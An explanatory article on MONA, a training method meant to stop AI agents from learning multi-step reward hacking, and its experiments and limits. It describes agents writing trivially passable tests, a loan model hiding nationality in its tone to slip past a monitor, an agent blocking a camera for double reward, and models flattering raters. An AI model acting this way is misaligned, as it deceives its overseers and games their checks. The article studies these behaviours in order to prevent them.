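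In the experiment, the model did learn under ordinary training to write tests that were trivially easy to pass. It earned high measured reward, but its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better programs. The researchers had to tell the model at the start that it was a bad programmer, because otherwise it was too good at the task for training to show much effect.

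In the second environment, a model rewrote each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to accept or reject it. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality predicted the right decision perfectly and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

Ordinary training taught the model to hide the applicant's nationality in its tone. It described the finances of a Welsh applicant, whom it should accept, favourably. When the researchers changed only the nationality to English, it described the same finances as leaving "very little disposable income". MONA scored about as high as a model can without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

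The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a grid in which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. An agent that plans far enough ahead blocks the camera with one box and then pushes both into the hole for double the reward. An agent trained with MONA learned to push in just one. According to *MONA three month later*, a follow-up post by the same researchers, MONA training also removed this strategy from an agent that already used it.

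The approval in these experiments came from language models or calculations, so they don't show how MONA would work with human overseers.

### What MONA gives up

An agent trained with MONA will almost by definition earn less measured reward than one trained to maximise it. Some of the lost reward would have come from cheating, but some would have come from good strategies that the overseer could not foresee. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, AlphaGo played a move, the game's 37th, that looked like a blunder to experts, who later recognised it as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think an agent trained with MONA would have had great difficulty learning to play it.

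MONA's developers considered this drawback too great for the systems of early 2025. In a discussion of *MONA managed myopia with approval feedback*, a post introducing the method, one of them explained that there was not yet much serious reward hacking to prevent. That reason has since weakened. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites METR's finding that such behaviour became increasingly evident during early and mid 2025. It also lists a test in which the rate of reward hacking was 80%, both with and without "Please do not cheat" in the prompt. MONA would help only with hacking that takes several steps, and these figures don't show how much of it did.

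No company appears to have reported using MONA to train a large model. Independent evidence is also limited. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) used data released by Google DeepMind to confirm the original difference between ordinary training and MONA. A neural network trained in the ordinary way cheated 91.5% of the time and did the task properly 7.7% of the time. One trained with MONA never cheated and did the task properly 99.9% of the time.

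The approval in that version was exact. Heath replaced it with approval from simple classifiers trained on examples, as a rough stand-in for an imperfect overseer. The best agent still never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. These were mostly single runs of at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. The results provide little evidence about safety, since an agent that usually fails at the task may not have learned enough to cheat either.

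### Persuasion within a single step

MONA removes the reward for preparing a trick now and benefiting later, but not the reward for misleading the overseer now. Farquhar and colleagues use a causal diagram to show that the agent keeps an incentive to influence its current approval, for example by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well. Other tricks also need only a single step. In the programming environment, the agent could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer.

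*MONA three month later* points out that the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate individual replies, is already much like MONA. Yet this training can teach a model to flatter users or to make its wrong answers more convincing.

Shorter steps would help because the overseer would have less to check at a time. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. But a single step might be a long report, and a persuasive claim can fit into one sentence.

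The overseer could also wait to see what happens before giving a score, which would expose a false booking confirmation, for example. But approval based on results can bring back multi-step hacking. In the loan environment, the researchers scored each rewritten application by the decision a separate, unchanging model made after reading it. The agent again learned to convey nationality through its tone, because this led the other model to the profitable decision.

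Delegating the forecast to a better predictor carries a similar risk. Traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward without mentioning the trick. Farquhar and colleagues would therefore keep approval independent of actual results and use other methods, such as scalable oversight, to help the overseer judge each step.
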